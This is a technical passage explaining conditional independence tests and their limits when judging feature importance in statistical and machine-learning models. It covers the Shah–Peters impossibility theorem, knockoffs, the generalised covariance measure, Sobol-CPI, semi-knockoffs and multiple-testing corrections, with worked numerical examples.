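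Suppose X_j and Y are fair coins that agree 55% of the time in every cell. An analyst who knew that Z was irrelevant could pool all 10,000 rows and would find agreement ten standard errors above 50%. If the analyst has to compare rows within cells, only pairs whose two rows differ in both X_j and Y are informative, which is about 12 of the 48. X_j and Y would agree in both rows of 7 of these 12 pairs on average, compared with 6 under independence, and that difference is far too small to detect reliably.

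Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, prove a general limit. If a test has a false alarm rate of at most α for every conditionally independent distribution with a discrete Z, then

power ≤ α · ρ + (1 − ρ) + n(n − 1)/J.

Here n is the number of rows, J is any whole number that is at least n(n − 1), and ρ is the probability that J independent draws of Z are all different. With 100 rows, 46 independent fair binary features in Z, α = 5% and J = 990,000, the bound is 6.7%. So no valid test on such data can do much better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

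The difficulty therefore depends on whether values of Z repeat in the data. Computers store every number with a limited number of digits, so all recorded data is technically discrete, but this doesn't help if no two rows have the same value of Z.

However, a test can work without many rows in every cell. When X_j and Y have only a few categories, Kim and colleagues show that shuffling within cells detects a fixed-size departure from conditional independence once the number of rows reaches some multiple of M^(7/8), where M is the number of cells. For 20 binary features, M^(7/8) is about 185,000, though the theory does not specify the multiple.

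### The theorem

The theorem of Shah and Peters has three conditions:

- X_j, Y and Z have a joint probability density.
- The analyst has n independent rows, where n can be any number.
- The test has a false alarm rate of at most α for every distribution with a density under which X_j ⟂ Y | Z.

The power of the test is then at most α against every distribution that has a density and under which X_j and Y are conditionally dependent. This holds even if the test uses random numbers or all the variables lie within known bounds. Only Z has to be continuous, so the theorem also covers binary features and outcomes.

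Without assumptions, even strong dependence cannot be reliably detected. Shah and Peters prove that some dependent distributions are far from every conditionally independent one. If you compare such a distribution with any conditionally independent one, the probability of some event differs by at least about 1/24.

Sutherland compares the theorem with a 1956 result by Bahadur and Savage about testing whether a variable has a mean of zero. If the analyst assumes only that the variance is finite, no test of the mean with a uniform guarantee against false alarms has useful power either. People still have good reason to use the t-test, so an impossibility theorem like this doesn't make a test worthless. But while known bounds on the variable are enough to make its mean testable, they don't help with testing conditional independence.

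### Hiding one variable inside another

The proof shows how to turn a dependent distribution into a conditionally independent one while hardly changing the data.

1. Suppose that a test rejects some dependent distribution with a probability above α.
2. Round X_j and Z, and write the digits of X_j after those of Z. For example, if Z = 0.4137 and X_j = 0.62, the new value of Z is 0.413762.
3. The new Z reveals the rounded X_j, which therefore adds no information about Y. The null hypothesis is now true.
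4. If the digits of X_j start far enough along, the data are almost the same as before. The test therefore still rejects with a probability above α, which breaks its guarantee against false alarms.

Shah and Peters work with binary digits and add a little noise so that the new variables have a density. To handle tests whose result could flip after a tiny change in the data, they consider many ways of hiding X_j and show that at least one leaves the probability of rejection almost unchanged.

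Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*, give a simpler construction. They divide the ranges of X_j, Y and Z into, say, 100 intervals each. They then cut each interval of Z into 10,000 slices, one for every combination of an X_j interval and a Y interval. Within its interval, they move each row's Z value to the slice that matches the row's combination, and they redraw X_j and Y at random within their intervals. The slice now determines which intervals X_j and Y are in, and within those intervals the two are independent. No value has moved by more than 1% of its range.

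An example from He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, shows what this means for importance. Let Z be a standard normal variable and D the digit in its thirtieth decimal place. X_j and Y each equal D plus independent noise with variance 1. Their correlation is 0.89, but X_j is redundant given the exact value of Z, so its importance is zero. If a forecaster knows Z only to ten decimal places, X_j is important, because it reduces the expected squared error in predicting Y from 9.25 to 1.89. As with the imperfectly measured cause in the six-feature example, the right score depends on which version of Z the analyst means.

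### Guarantees that hold only eventually

Many tests come with a weaker guarantee, called pointwise asymptotic level. For each conditionally independent distribution, the false alarm rate eventually falls to α or below as the sample grows. The required sample size may differ between distributions, and no single size is enough for all of them.

Shah and Peters demonstrate the problem with X_j = f(Z) + noise and Y = f(Z) + separate noise, where

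f(z) = exp(−z²/2) · sin(az).

X_j and Y are conditionally independent for every value of a, but f oscillates faster as a grows, which makes it harder to learn. At each of the sample sizes 100, 1,000 and 10,000, Shah and Peters found an a for which their own test had a false alarm rate above 5%.

Sutherland proves that no conditional independence test for continuous variables can have the weaker guarantee, pointwise asymptotic level α, and also detect every dependence. For any test with this guarantee, there are dependent distributions against which its power stays arbitrarily close to α, however large the sample becomes. Two earlier publications had claimed tests with both properties, but their proofs contained errors, and the question remained open until Sutherland's paper.

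The news is not all bad, because Sutherland also constructs a test with some power against every dependence. Let Δ be a particular measure of conditional dependence that lies between 0 and 1 and is zero exactly under conditional independence. The analyst chooses a threshold δ, and the power of the test approaches

α + (1 − α) · min(1, Δ/δ).

With α = 5%, the limit is 100% if Δ is at least δ, and 52.5% if Δ is half of δ. Lowering the threshold towards zero as the sample grows would make the test detect every dependence, but for some conditionally independent distribution, its false alarm rate would then repeatedly come arbitrarily close to 100%. The test also has no guaranteed false alarm rate at any particular sample size.

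### What smoothness buys

If the distributions of X_j and Y change only gradually with Z, the late digits of Z cannot encode X_j. Neykov and colleagues assume that the distributions at any two values z and z′ differ by at most a constant times |z − z′|. Rows with similar values of Z then serve as approximate repeats of the same value. Their test divides the range of Z into bins, measures the dependence between X_j and Y in each bin and adds up the results. For 10,000 rows, with a few categories each for X_j and Y, their formula gives 40 bins.

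They then work out how far a distribution must be from conditional independence for a test to detect the dependence reliably in the worst case. The table shows how this distance shrinks as the sample size n grows. For comparison, the first row gives the usual rate for a linear model with normal noise.

| Setting | Smallest detectable departure, up to a constant | Rows needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
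| linear model with normal noise | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| X_j and Y with a few categories, one continuous conditioning feature | n^(−2/5) | 5.7 times as many |
| all three continuous | n^(−2/7) | 11 times as many |
| all continuous, two conditioning features | n^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |

The last two rows of the table are cases of a general rate, n^(−2s/((4 + d)s + 2)), with s = 1. Here d is the number of conditioning features and s measures how smooth the joint density of X_j and Y is. If the same formula held for 19 conditioning features, halving the detectable departure would take about 5,800 times as many samples. Smoothness makes testing possible, but testing still takes a lot of data when the conditioning set contains all the other features of a typical data set.

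Binning can also make X_j and Y look dependent when they are independent given Z, because Z still varies a little within each bin and both may rise with it. Kim and colleagues study how narrow the bins must be if the analyst shuffles X_j or Y within them. Under their weakest smoothness condition, the bin width must shrink faster than n^(−1/2), where n is the number of rows. Under stronger conditions, it must shrink faster than n^(−1/4). For 10,000 rows and Z ranging from 0 to 1, these benchmarks are 0.01 and 0.1.

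More data thus require narrower bins, because smaller biases become detectable in a larger sample. Bins that are too wide can push the false alarm rate toward 100%, but making them too narrow leaves most with too few rows to detect dependence. Kim and colleagues reduce this tradeoff by shuffling within narrow bins and measuring dependence over wider ones. But with three conditioning features, a bin width of 0.01 already produces a million cells.

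Other assumptions can replace this one. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Wasserstein Conditional Independence Testing* (Neykov, Wasserman and colleagues, 2023) uses a weaker form of smoothness that allows single values to have positive probability. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) assumes a monotone relationship. If the analyst knows the distribution of X_j given Z, for instance because an experimenter assigned X_j at random by a known rule, they can test conditional independence by redrawing X_j from that distribution, just as they would test marginal independence by shuffling.

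Methods that don't test for conditional independence still need assumptions. Azadkia, Taeb and Bühlmann (2021), in *A Fast Non-parametric Approach for Local Causal Structure Learning*, find the Markov boundary by repeatedly adding the feature that most increases an estimate of predictive power. They prove that the probability of finding exactly the right set approaches 100% as the sample grows. The proof assumes smoothness and that, until the selected set is a Markov blanket, adding some feature always improves the predictions by at least a fixed amount. The lamp with two switches violates the second assumption, because neither switch helps on its own.

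### Why tests fail on ordinary data

Tests of conditional independence often raise too many false alarms, even though real data rarely have anything hidden in the thirtieth decimal place. He and colleagues trace the false alarms to imperfect predictions. Many tests predict X_j from Z and Y from Z, then check whether the two sets of prediction errors are related. If both predictions miss the same pattern in Z, that pattern remains in both sets of errors and makes them look related.

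Suppose that X_j and Y each equal the same function of Z plus independent noise with variance 1, and that the models predicting them from Z both miss the same part of this function, which has variance 0.1. The prediction errors then have a correlation of 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, although X_j and Y are conditionally independent given Z. A 5% test of this correlation would wrongly reject conditional independence in about 15% of samples of 100 rows, 82% of samples of 1,000 and nearly all samples of 10,000. Testing on more rows raises this error rate unless the models also improve.

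He et al. study tests that use kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two data points are. They prove that if the analyst knew exactly how X_j and Y depend on Z, such a test could keep its false alarm rate at or below α and still detect every dependence given enough data. The whole difficulty is therefore in estimating those two relationships.

In one of their simulations, the test's false alarm rate was 21% when the averages of X_j and Y and the dependence between them involved the same components of Z. When the averages and the dependence involved different components, the rate was 10%, but the test also missed 8% of true dependences, compared with none in the first case.

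Tests can also miss a dependence that changes sign. If X_j and Y are positively related for some values of Z and negatively for others, the average relationship may be zero, and a test based on the average won't find it. A kernel that compares only rows with similar values of Z can detect this pattern if its width suits the data. But He and colleagues found that choosing the width to maximize power also tends to pick up patterns that the prediction models missed. With 200 training rows, this sharply raised the false alarm rate for some widths, but with 1,000 the rate stayed under control.

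### What the theorem means for importance scores

Reyero Lobo and colleagues link importance scores to conditional independence tests, so the impossibility theorem also applies to deciding which features are important from their scores. Declaring a feature important when its estimated score exceeds a cutoff is a test of conditional independence. Without assumptions about the data, a cutoff that keeps false alarms to 5% for all continuous distributions therefore cannot detect any truly important feature more than 5% of the time.

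Confidence intervals have the same problem. If a 95% interval covered the true score for every continuous distribution, it would exclude zero at most 5% of the time for conditionally independent features, and so, by the theorem, at most 5% of the time for all other features too. A published interval that lies clearly above zero must therefore rely on some assumption, such as a linear model or a sufficiently accurate estimate of how X_j depends on the other features.

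Even when the assumptions are correct, failing to reject is weak evidence that a score is zero. Suppose half of the features in a study have a partial correlation of 0.1 with the outcome and the other half have none. With 100 rows, a conventional test detects such a correlation about one time in six. Of the features for which the test detects no correlation, 47% have one, compared with 50% before testing. An algorithm that deletes a feature, or removes an arrow from a causal graph, after every non-rejection would make many mistakes here.

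### Testing whether importance is negligible

Someone deciding whether to keep measuring a feature rarely needs to know that its importance is exactly zero. A more useful question is whether it is smaller than some threshold. To answer it, the analyst reverses the roles of the hypotheses: the null hypothesis is now that the importance is at least as large as the threshold, and rejecting it supports the claim that the feature is negligible. (The threshold in Sutherland's test does a different job. There the null hypothesis is still exact independence, and the threshold marks the dependence that the test is sure to detect eventually.)

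In a linear model with normal noise, a feature with a partial correlation of 0.1 removes 1% of the squared error left by the other features. If an analyst sets the threshold at 0.1 and estimates a partial correlation of 0.05, the conclusion depends on the sample size.

| Rows | Approximate 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.15 to 0.24 | could be zero, negligible or important |
| 1,000 | −0.01 to 0.11 | could still be zero, negligible or important |
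| 10,000 | 0.03 to 0.07 | not zero, but negligible |

A conventional test would give "not significant" for the first two samples and "significant" for the third, although only the third shows that the feature can safely be removed.

A threshold does not remove the need for assumptions, because the late digits of Z can conceal strong dependence as easily as independence. Suppose that Z is uniform between 0 and 1 and that its thirtieth decimal digit sets one switch of the stairwell lamp, up if the digit is even and down if it is odd. X_j is the other switch, and Y is whether the lamp is on. Given the exact value of Z, X_j completely determines Y, so its importance is as large as it can be. But X_j and Y look unrelated to an analyst who can't read that digit. For any given test and sample size, using a late enough digit to set the switch makes this case practically indistinguishable from true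 independence.

Anyone who claims that a feature is negligible should therefore state both the threshold and the assumption behind it, for example "the partial correlation is below 0.1, assuming a linear model with normal noise".

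## Tests that attach error rates to importance scores, and how they perform

No test of conditional independence works for all continuous data, so every test of an importance score assumes something about the data. Its stated false alarm rate is reliable only to the extent that this assumption holds. Some tests require the analyst to know the distribution of the features. Others require accurate regressions, or a model and synthetic copies of the features that are accurate enough in combination.

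### Copies from a known feature distribution

Candès and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the joint distribution of the features but nothing about how the outcome depends on them, which reverses the usual assumptions in regression. The assumption about the features is realistic when experimenters set the features themselves, as in gene knockout experiments. It is nearly true when many data sets record the features without the outcome, as often happens in genetics.

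Their conditional randomization test uses this knowledge to test one feature at a time:

1. Choose a statistic T that measures how strongly X_j and Y are related, such as the size of X_j's coefficient in a regression.
2. Replace each value of X_j with a random draw from its distribution given the other features in that row.
3. Compute T again with the new column, and repeat until there are M such copies.
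4. Calculate the p-value, p = (1 + number of copies whose T is at least as large as the real one) / (1 + M).

If X_j is redundant, the real column is one more draw from the same distribution. Rejecting when p is at most 5% therefore gives a false alarm rate of at most 5% for any sample size and any statistic, as with shuffling for marginal independence.

The test can be very slow. With M copies of a feature, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(M + 1), and an analyst who tests 300 features may need p-values as small as 0.05/300. That takes 5,999 copies of each feature, or about 1.8 million values of T, each of which may involve fitting a model.

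*Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) describes two shortcuts. The holdout randomization test fits a single model and recomputes only its error on held-out rows, so fewer rows are left for training. The distilled test regresses Y on the other features once, then checks whether X_j is related to what remains. The first regression can remove signal as well as noise. In one of the paper's simulations, an important feature had a redundant noisy copy that correlated with it at about 0.89. The distilled test had low power because the first regression could already predict most of Y from the copy.

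### Knockoffs

The knockoff method avoids the repeated draws by making one synthetic copy, or knockoff, of every feature at once. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of features and knockoffs unchanged. The knockoffs must also carry no information about Y beyond what the real features carry, and constructing them without looking at Y guarantees this.

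The analyst then fits one model to the real features and the knockoffs together. Candès and colleagues suggest the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. The score W_j is the absolute value of X_j's coefficient minus the absolute value of its knockoff's coefficient. An important feature should have a larger coefficient than its knockoff in absolute value, which makes its score positive. A redundant feature is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative.

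This makes the negative scores a way to count mistakes. If two features score −t or lower, then about two redundant features have probably scored t or higher as well. The method selects all features that score at least t, where t is the smallest cutoff for which

(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ q.

If 30 scores are above the cutoff and two are below its negative, the ratio is (1 + 2)/30, or 10%. The procedure keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of redundant features among those selected, at or below q. This guarantee holds at any sample size, as does that of the conditional randomization test.

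Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method must select at least ten features or none at q = 10%, so it could never select anything in the six-feature example, even with unlimited data. Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, criticize the method for needing many features to find true ones reliably and for giving no confidence interval for an individual feature.

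Knockoff tests also need a lot of data when features are strongly correlated, because they must distinguish each feature from a near-duplicate. If two normal features with variance 1 have a correlation of 0.9 and are treated symmetrically, each must have a correlation of at least 0.8 with its own knockoff. If the correlation between the features is 0.99, that minimum rises to 0.98.

Using knockoffs on data from a study of Crohn's disease, Candès and colleagues made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis. Nobody knows the full list of relevant genetic variants, so this comparison doesn't show how many of the additional discoveries are correct.

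### The cost of a wrong feature distribution

Analysts usually have to estimate the distribution of X_j given the other features. Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, show how much an error in it can matter. They prove that the false alarm rate of the conditional randomization test is at most

α + total variation distance,

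where the total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and assumed distributions give to any event. The distance concerns the whole column of X_j, so small errors in each row accumulate.

Suppose that X_j is normal given the other features and that the analyst's estimate of its mean is too low by 0.1 standard deviations in every row. The distance is 0.38 for 100 rows and 0.89 for 1,000. If the analyst used the column's average as the statistic, a 5% test would give a false positive 26% of the time with 100 rows and 94% of the time with 1,000. The average would be a strange choice, since it ignores Y. A correlation between X_j and Y would be unaffected, because adding a constant to a column does not change its correlations. Berrett and colleagues also expect simple statistics to be more robust than the worst case suggests.

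They also propose a more robust version, the conditional permutation test. It rearranges the existing values of X_j instead of drawing new ones, favouring arrangements that are plausible given the other features. Two rows are likely to swap values if each value would fit well in the other row. In the example above, this test remains exactly valid because the constant error changes the probability of every arrangement by the same factor. In their simulations, it often had a far lower false alarm rate than the randomization test when the assumed distribution was wrong.

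Additional rows without outcomes can make the estimated distribution of X_j given the other features accurate enough. If that distribution has k unknown parameters and the test uses n rows, Berrett and colleagues find that the number of additional rows should be much larger than n · k. A test with 1,000 rows and 20 parameters would need far more than 20,000 additional rows. A genetics consortium may have that many, but a hospital with one table of patients probably does not.

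### Two accurate regressions

The generalised covariance measure, which Shah and Peters proposed alongside their impossibility theorem, needs only averages instead of whole distributions. The analyst predicts X_j from the other features, predicts Y from the other features, and multiplies the two prediction errors in each row:

R_i = (x_i − predicted x_i) · (y_i − predicted y_i).

The test statistic is

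T = √n · (mean of the R_i) / (standard deviation of the R_i).

If the predictions are perfect and conditional independence holds, the R_i average to zero and T is approximately standard normal in large samples. A value of T far from zero is evidence against conditional independence.

The predictions can be imperfect, but the product of their two mean squared errors must shrink faster than 1/n, which happens if both errors shrink faster than 1/√n. Prediction errors can shift the mean of the R_i by as much as the square root of that product, and this shift must become small compared with the random variation in the mean, which shrinks like 1/√n. One very accurate regression can therefore compensate for a mediocre one. In the earlier example where both models missed the same part of a function, with variance 0.1, the product stayed at 0.01 however many rows there were, so the false alarm rate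 rose towards 100%.

The measure detects only relationships that leave the two errors correlated. Suppose Y = X_j² + noise, where X_j is symmetric around zero and unrelated to the other features. High and low values of X_j both go with high values of Y, so the covariance is zero. A test at the 5% level detects this dependence about 5% of the time, even with a million rows.

A later method, the projected covariance measure, replaces X_j with a more useful form of the feature. It uses part of the data to estimate how the best prediction of Y changes when X_j is added to the other features. In this example, the result is roughly X_j². The method then calculates the covariance on the remaining rows, using the new variable. If X_j is standard normal, the covariance is 2 instead of 0. Splitting the data leaves fewer rows for the test, and the method still misses features that affect only the spread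 of Y, as in the train-delay example.

### Testing the score itself

Watson and Wright provide a p-value for the conditional predictive impact, the rise in a model's loss when a knockoff replaces X_j. They average this rise over held-out rows and divide the average by its standard error to get the statistic for a one-sided t-test. For small samples, they use Fisher's exact test instead.

This test works for any model and any number of features, but the null hypothesis is now that the fitted model predicts no better with the real feature than with the knockoff. If the model has failed to learn how X_j matters, this hypothesis is true even when X_j is important, so a high p-value may result from a poor model.

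A test on a single set of held-out rows also applies to only one fitted model. To draw conclusions about the learning algorithm, the analyst has to refit it on many random splits of the data. Because the training sets overlap, the scores are not independent, and an ordinary t-test across the splits would understate the uncertainty. The paper on *xplainfi* describes a corrected t-test that uses a larger variance. The package warns users who apply it with fewer than 10 splits, and the paper cites a recommendation of 25.

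### Why an ordinary t-test can fail at zero

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, warn that ordinary t-tests are not valid for LOCO and CFI scores, because the leading term of the score's variance vanishes when the true score is zero. For LOCO under squared error, the rise in loss in one row is

2eδ + δ²,

where e is the full model's prediction error and δ is the difference between the predictions of the two models. If the feature is important, δ remains substantial and the average over many rows is approximately normal. If it is redundant, both models approach the same predictor, so δ and the variance shrink towards zero.

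Any systematic difference between the two fitted models may be as large as the standard error, which can distort the test. A small variance alone would not, because the t-statistic divides by the standard deviation. For example, suppose one redundant feature is added to a linear regression with as many test rows as training rows. The useless coefficient makes the full model slightly worse, which lowers the t-statistic. A 5% test then gives a false positive only about 2.4% of the time, however large the sample.

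With other learning algorithms, the test can make the opposite error and give a false alarm. Two random forests differ by chance as well as by their features. If the forest without X_j happens to have a squared error 0.01 higher, and the differences between rows have a standard deviation of 0.2, then 10,000 test rows give a t-statistic of 5, and more rows would make a false alarm even more likely.

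The objection applies less to the conditional predictive impact, because with accurate copies a redundant feature's expected score is exactly zero for any fixed model. Copies with small errors may also be good enough. For linear models with normal features, Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that CFI's bias for a redundant feature shrinks at the rate 1/n², while LOCO's shrinks only at the rate 1/n. The standard error also shrinks at the rate 1/n in this setting if the test set grows with the training set, so CFI's bias becomes negligible relative to the standard error but LOCO's does not.

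In 2023, Williamson and others proposed a remedy for LOCO: evaluate the two models on separate rows. Each model's average loss then keeps a positive variance, and the difference is approximately normal even when the true importance is zero. But the difference is also noisier, because evaluating both models on the same rows would cancel most of the noise they have in common. Another remedy evaluates both models on the same rows but raises the threshold for rejection by c/√n, where c is a constant.

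The following table shows how much these remedies weaken the test of P in the six-feature example, where P has a LOCO score of 0.1. The figures are for one-sided 5% tests with optimal predictors and a normal approximation, and c is the standard deviation of Y.

| Test of P | Power with 200 test rows | Power with 1,000 test rows |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary t-test on the same rows | 91% | almost 100% |
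| separate rows for the two models | 23% | 65% |
| same rows, bar raised by c/√n | 1% | 92% |

The 91% figure shows how much information the remedies discard, but it does not justify using the ordinary test, because that test's false alarm rate is unreliable.

### Sobol-CPI

Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose Sobol-CPI, which estimates the same quantity as LOCO without refitting the model. It averages the model's predictions for each row over several redraws of X_j, then rescales the rise in error to remove the bias from using a limited number of redraws. A single redraw works best for recognizing redundant features, but many redraws give better estimates of how important the other features are.

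Because the bias falls faster, the threshold can be raised by less than c/√n. A simulation with 100 correlated features, a quarter of them important, used a term proportional to 1/n. Sobol-CPI with one redraw had the highest power of the methods compared and kept its false alarm rate at 5%. LOCO with separate rows had little power and needed a large sample to control its false alarms.

The Wilcoxon test is an alternative that needs no correction term. It ranks the differences in loss by size and checks whether the positive ones tend to be larger or more numerous than the negative ones. With perfect copies, its false alarm rate is exact at any sample size. With estimated copies, the rate exceeds the chosen level by at most the total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions, the same limit as for the conditional randomization test.

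The truly important features in a breast cancer data set are unknown, so Reyero Lobo and colleagues added an artificial redundant feature to check for false alarms. The tests with a correction term selected no features, while Sobol-CPI with the Wilcoxon test selected some and still controlled its errors on the artificial feature.

### Semi-knockoffs

Sobol-CPI still needs separate training and test rows. A model fitted to the real values of X_j predicts those same rows better than it would with a copy, even if the feature is redundant. Semi-knockoffs avoid the split by never evaluating the model on the real column. Instead, the method creates two synthetic versions of X_j:

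- **Without the outcome:** predict X_j from the other features, then add a prediction error taken from a random row.
- **With the outcome:** do the same, but use Y as well as the other features to predict X_j.

A Wilcoxon test compares the model's losses with two versions of X_j, one made by a regression that includes Y and one by a regression that leaves it out. If X_j is redundant, Y does not help to predict it, so the two regressions agree and the versions are interchangeable. If X_j is important, the version made with Y usually leads to better predictions. The same idea works with the knockoff cutoff, which controls the false discovery rate.

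Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that both error guarantees hold at any sample size if the analyst knows the two regressions exactly. They also show that if the regressions are instead estimated with a suitable penalty on large coefficients, the two fits differ by order 1/√n when X_j is redundant. They conjecture, but do not prove, that this and the double robustness of the loss are enough to control false alarms.

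A difference of order 1/√n can be too large. If the analyst fits both regressions and the predictive model by ordinary least squares on the same rows, any chance correlation between a redundant X_j and Y enters both the model and the version of X_j made with Y. A one-sided 5% test of the average difference in loss would then raise a false alarm about 16% of the time, even in very large samples. The method therefore needs the lasso penalty, which solves the problem whenever it sets the coefficient of Y to exactly zero, because the two regressions are then identical.

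Semi-knockoffs also share a weakness with the generalised covariance measure. If Y = X_j² + noise and X_j is symmetric around zero, Y carries no information about the sign of X_j, so the best prediction of X_j is zero with or without Y. The two versions therefore have the same distribution, and the test has no useful power.

In simulations with 300 rows and 50 features, training on all the rows instead of splitting them increased power. In a linear example, gradient boosting (a method that adds many small decision trees) reached an R² of 0.91 without the split and 0.886 with it, and Semi-knockoffs clearly outperformed the holdout randomization test. In the example with a noisy copy, where the distilled test did badly, Semi-knockoffs with five random rearrangements of the prediction errors had the highest power of all the methods.

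### A graph with two redundant features

Blesch and colleagues tested the conditional predictive impact on a graph for which the correct answers are clear:

- X_1 → X_4 → Y
- X_2 → X_3 → Y

In the basic version, each arrow has a weight of 0.5 and all the noise terms are normal with variance 1. All four features are associated with Y, but given the others, X_1 adds nothing to X_4 and X_2 adds nothing to X_3, so only X_3 and X_4 should get nonzero scores. With normal features, the test had high power and controlled false alarms for every knockoff method Blesch and colleagues used.

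They then split X_1 and X_3 into ten equally common categories each, labeled with random letters. They trained a random forest on two thirds of the rows and used the remaining third for a one-sided t-test at the 5% level. The table gives the approximate power over 500 simulated data sets.

| How the knockoffs were made | Total rows | Power |
|---|---|---|
| sequentially, with a separate model for each type of feature | 2,000 | 90% |
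| with a deep neural network | 7,000 | 70% |
| from a normal distribution | 7,000 | 50% |

The normal distribution is a poor fit because it generates values between the zeros and ones that encode each category, while the sequential method draws an actual category. Larger samples are also needed partly because X_3 has a weaker effect on Y, which is unrelated to knockoffs. The effects of the ten categories are equally spaced between −0.5 and 0.5, so X_3 contributes a variance of at most about 0.10 to Y, compared with 0.31 in the continuous version.

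For the redundant categorical feature X_1, the false alarm rate stayed close to 5% with all three kinds of knockoff. This is encouraging, but near-duplicate features would be a harder test. X_1 and X_4 have a correlation of only 0.45 in the continuous version, so a knockoff that reproduces their relationship badly does little harm.

### cARFi and the size of the leaves

In 2025, Blesch and colleagues repeated the ten-category experiment with cARFi, a score that generates its copies with an adversarial random forest. This forest learns to distinguish real rows from synthetic ones, and training stops when it no longer can. By then, the features are roughly independent within each leaf (a final group of similar rows). cARFi redraws X_j for a given row by sampling from leaves that match the row's other features.

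cARFi performed much like the sequential knockoffs. It had good power for X_3 and X_4 and mostly controlled false alarms for X_1 and X_2. Averaging over 20 redraws per row instead of one increased the power and made the false alarm rate more stable, especially in small samples. Generating 20 redraws was also much faster than generating 20 sets of sequential knockoffs.

The minimum number of rows in a leaf turned out to affect the error rates. In a separate simulation, Blesch and colleagues generated 10,000 data sets of 1,000 rows, each with ten correlated normal features. With at least 20 rows per leaf, the test rejected features with no effect 5% of the time. They also tried minimum sizes of 2, 5, 10, 50 and 100:

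- **Small leaves:** the redrawn values are close to the originals, so the loss hardly changes. False alarms fell slightly below 5%, and power fell too.
- **Large leaves:** the redrawn values lose some of their relation to the other features. Power rose, but false alarms rose slightly above 5%.

If a single leaf contained all the rows, redrawing X_j would amount to shuffling it, and the score would become PFI. Blesch and colleagues present leaf size as a way to choose a score between marginal and conditional importance, but it is a source of error when testing the zero-importance rule. The power of two methods can only be compared fairly at the same false alarm rate.

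With 20 rows per leaf, neural networks, support vector machines and random forests all reached 100% power as the effects grew. A linear model did so only when the true effects were linear. In the nonlinear setting, a feature raised Y when its value was in the middle half of its range and lowered Y otherwise. Such a feature has no correlation with Y, so a linear model cannot learn to use it, and accurate copies do not help.

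### Diamond prices

Blesch and colleagues also applied their test to the prices of 4,463 round diamonds. PFI gave high scores to length, width, depth and weight in carats. The conditional scores were instead highest for weight, colour and clarity. They explain that weight is approximately length × width × depth × 0.0061, so the three dimensions add nothing once the weight is known.

But the same formula means that the three dimensions together nearly determine the weight, so weight should have little conditional importance either. It may have scored highly because a random forest can use the weight more easily than the product of three columns. The knockoffs could also contribute, since the sequential method predicts each numerical feature with a linear regression, which cannot reproduce a product exactly. The example shows how marginal and conditional scores can differ, but the high score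 for weight is doubtful evidence that it carries information of its own.

### Testing many features at once

An analyst who tests 100 redundant features at the 5% level should expect five false alarms. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is 99.4%. The paper on *xplainfi* describes three standard corrections. Holm's method limits the probability of any false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg and Benjamini–Yekutieli methods limit the false discovery rate.

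Suppose six features have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.02, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. It selects only one feature, since 0.012 is above 0.01. Benjamini–Hochberg finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k · 0.05/6. The third p-value, 0.02, is below 0.025, so this method selects three features. Benjamini–Yekutieli divides these limits by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/6 = 2.45 and selects only one.

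The Benjamini–Yekutieli method's stricter limits make it valid for any dependence between the p-values, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg requires independence or certain kinds of positive dependence. Importance tests on the same data and model are rarely independent. The *xplainfi* paper recommends controlling the false discovery rate for exploration and the probability of any false alarm for confirmatory studies. Blesch and colleagues used Holm's method for the diamonds.

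A valid limit on the false discovery rate holds only on average. Candès and colleagues point out that with correlated p-values, most data sets may yield no false discoveries, while in a few a very high share of the discoveries are false. A researcher with one data set cannot tell which kind they have. The corrections also cannot repair invalid p-values, so bad copies or inaccurate regressions remain a problem after adjustment.

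### Tests on a model's own output

An analyst testing whether a neural network's output depends on a feature can generate as many labels as needed by running the network, so the relation between features and output does not have to be estimated. Candès and colleagues mention an ideal case, the sensitivity analysis of numerical models such as climate models, in which the analyst also chooses the distribution of the inputs. An auditor of medical software can also generate unlimited labels, but still does not know how one measurement is distributed given the others.

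Testing a deterministic model would require little statistics if the copies were accurate, because a single redraw that changed the output would prove that X_j is not redundant. If 1,000 independent redraws in different rows leave the output unchanged, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of redraws would change it.

The same procedure can give badly wrong results when the copies are inaccurate. In the earlier model x_1 − x_2, X_2 always equals X_1, and both features are redundant. A redraw of X_1 that is off by 0.01 changes the output, but only because it creates an impossible case. Labelling more such cases would not reveal the mistake. More real records would help, even without labels, because they improve the estimate of how X_1 and X_2 are related.

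Most neural networks respond at least slightly to every input, so an auditor may prefer to test whether the average change in the output exceeds a threshold.

P-values for a single prediction are easy to misread. Suppose an auditor redraws a patient's blood pressure 99 times and ranks the actual output among the redrawn ones. If the redraws are accurate, the patient's real blood pressure is a draw from the same distribution, so the actual output will rank in the top 5% for about 5% of patients, even if blood pressure completely determines the output. A low p-value means that this patient's blood pressure raises the output unusually far, and a patient can have a high p-value even when the model uses blood pressure.
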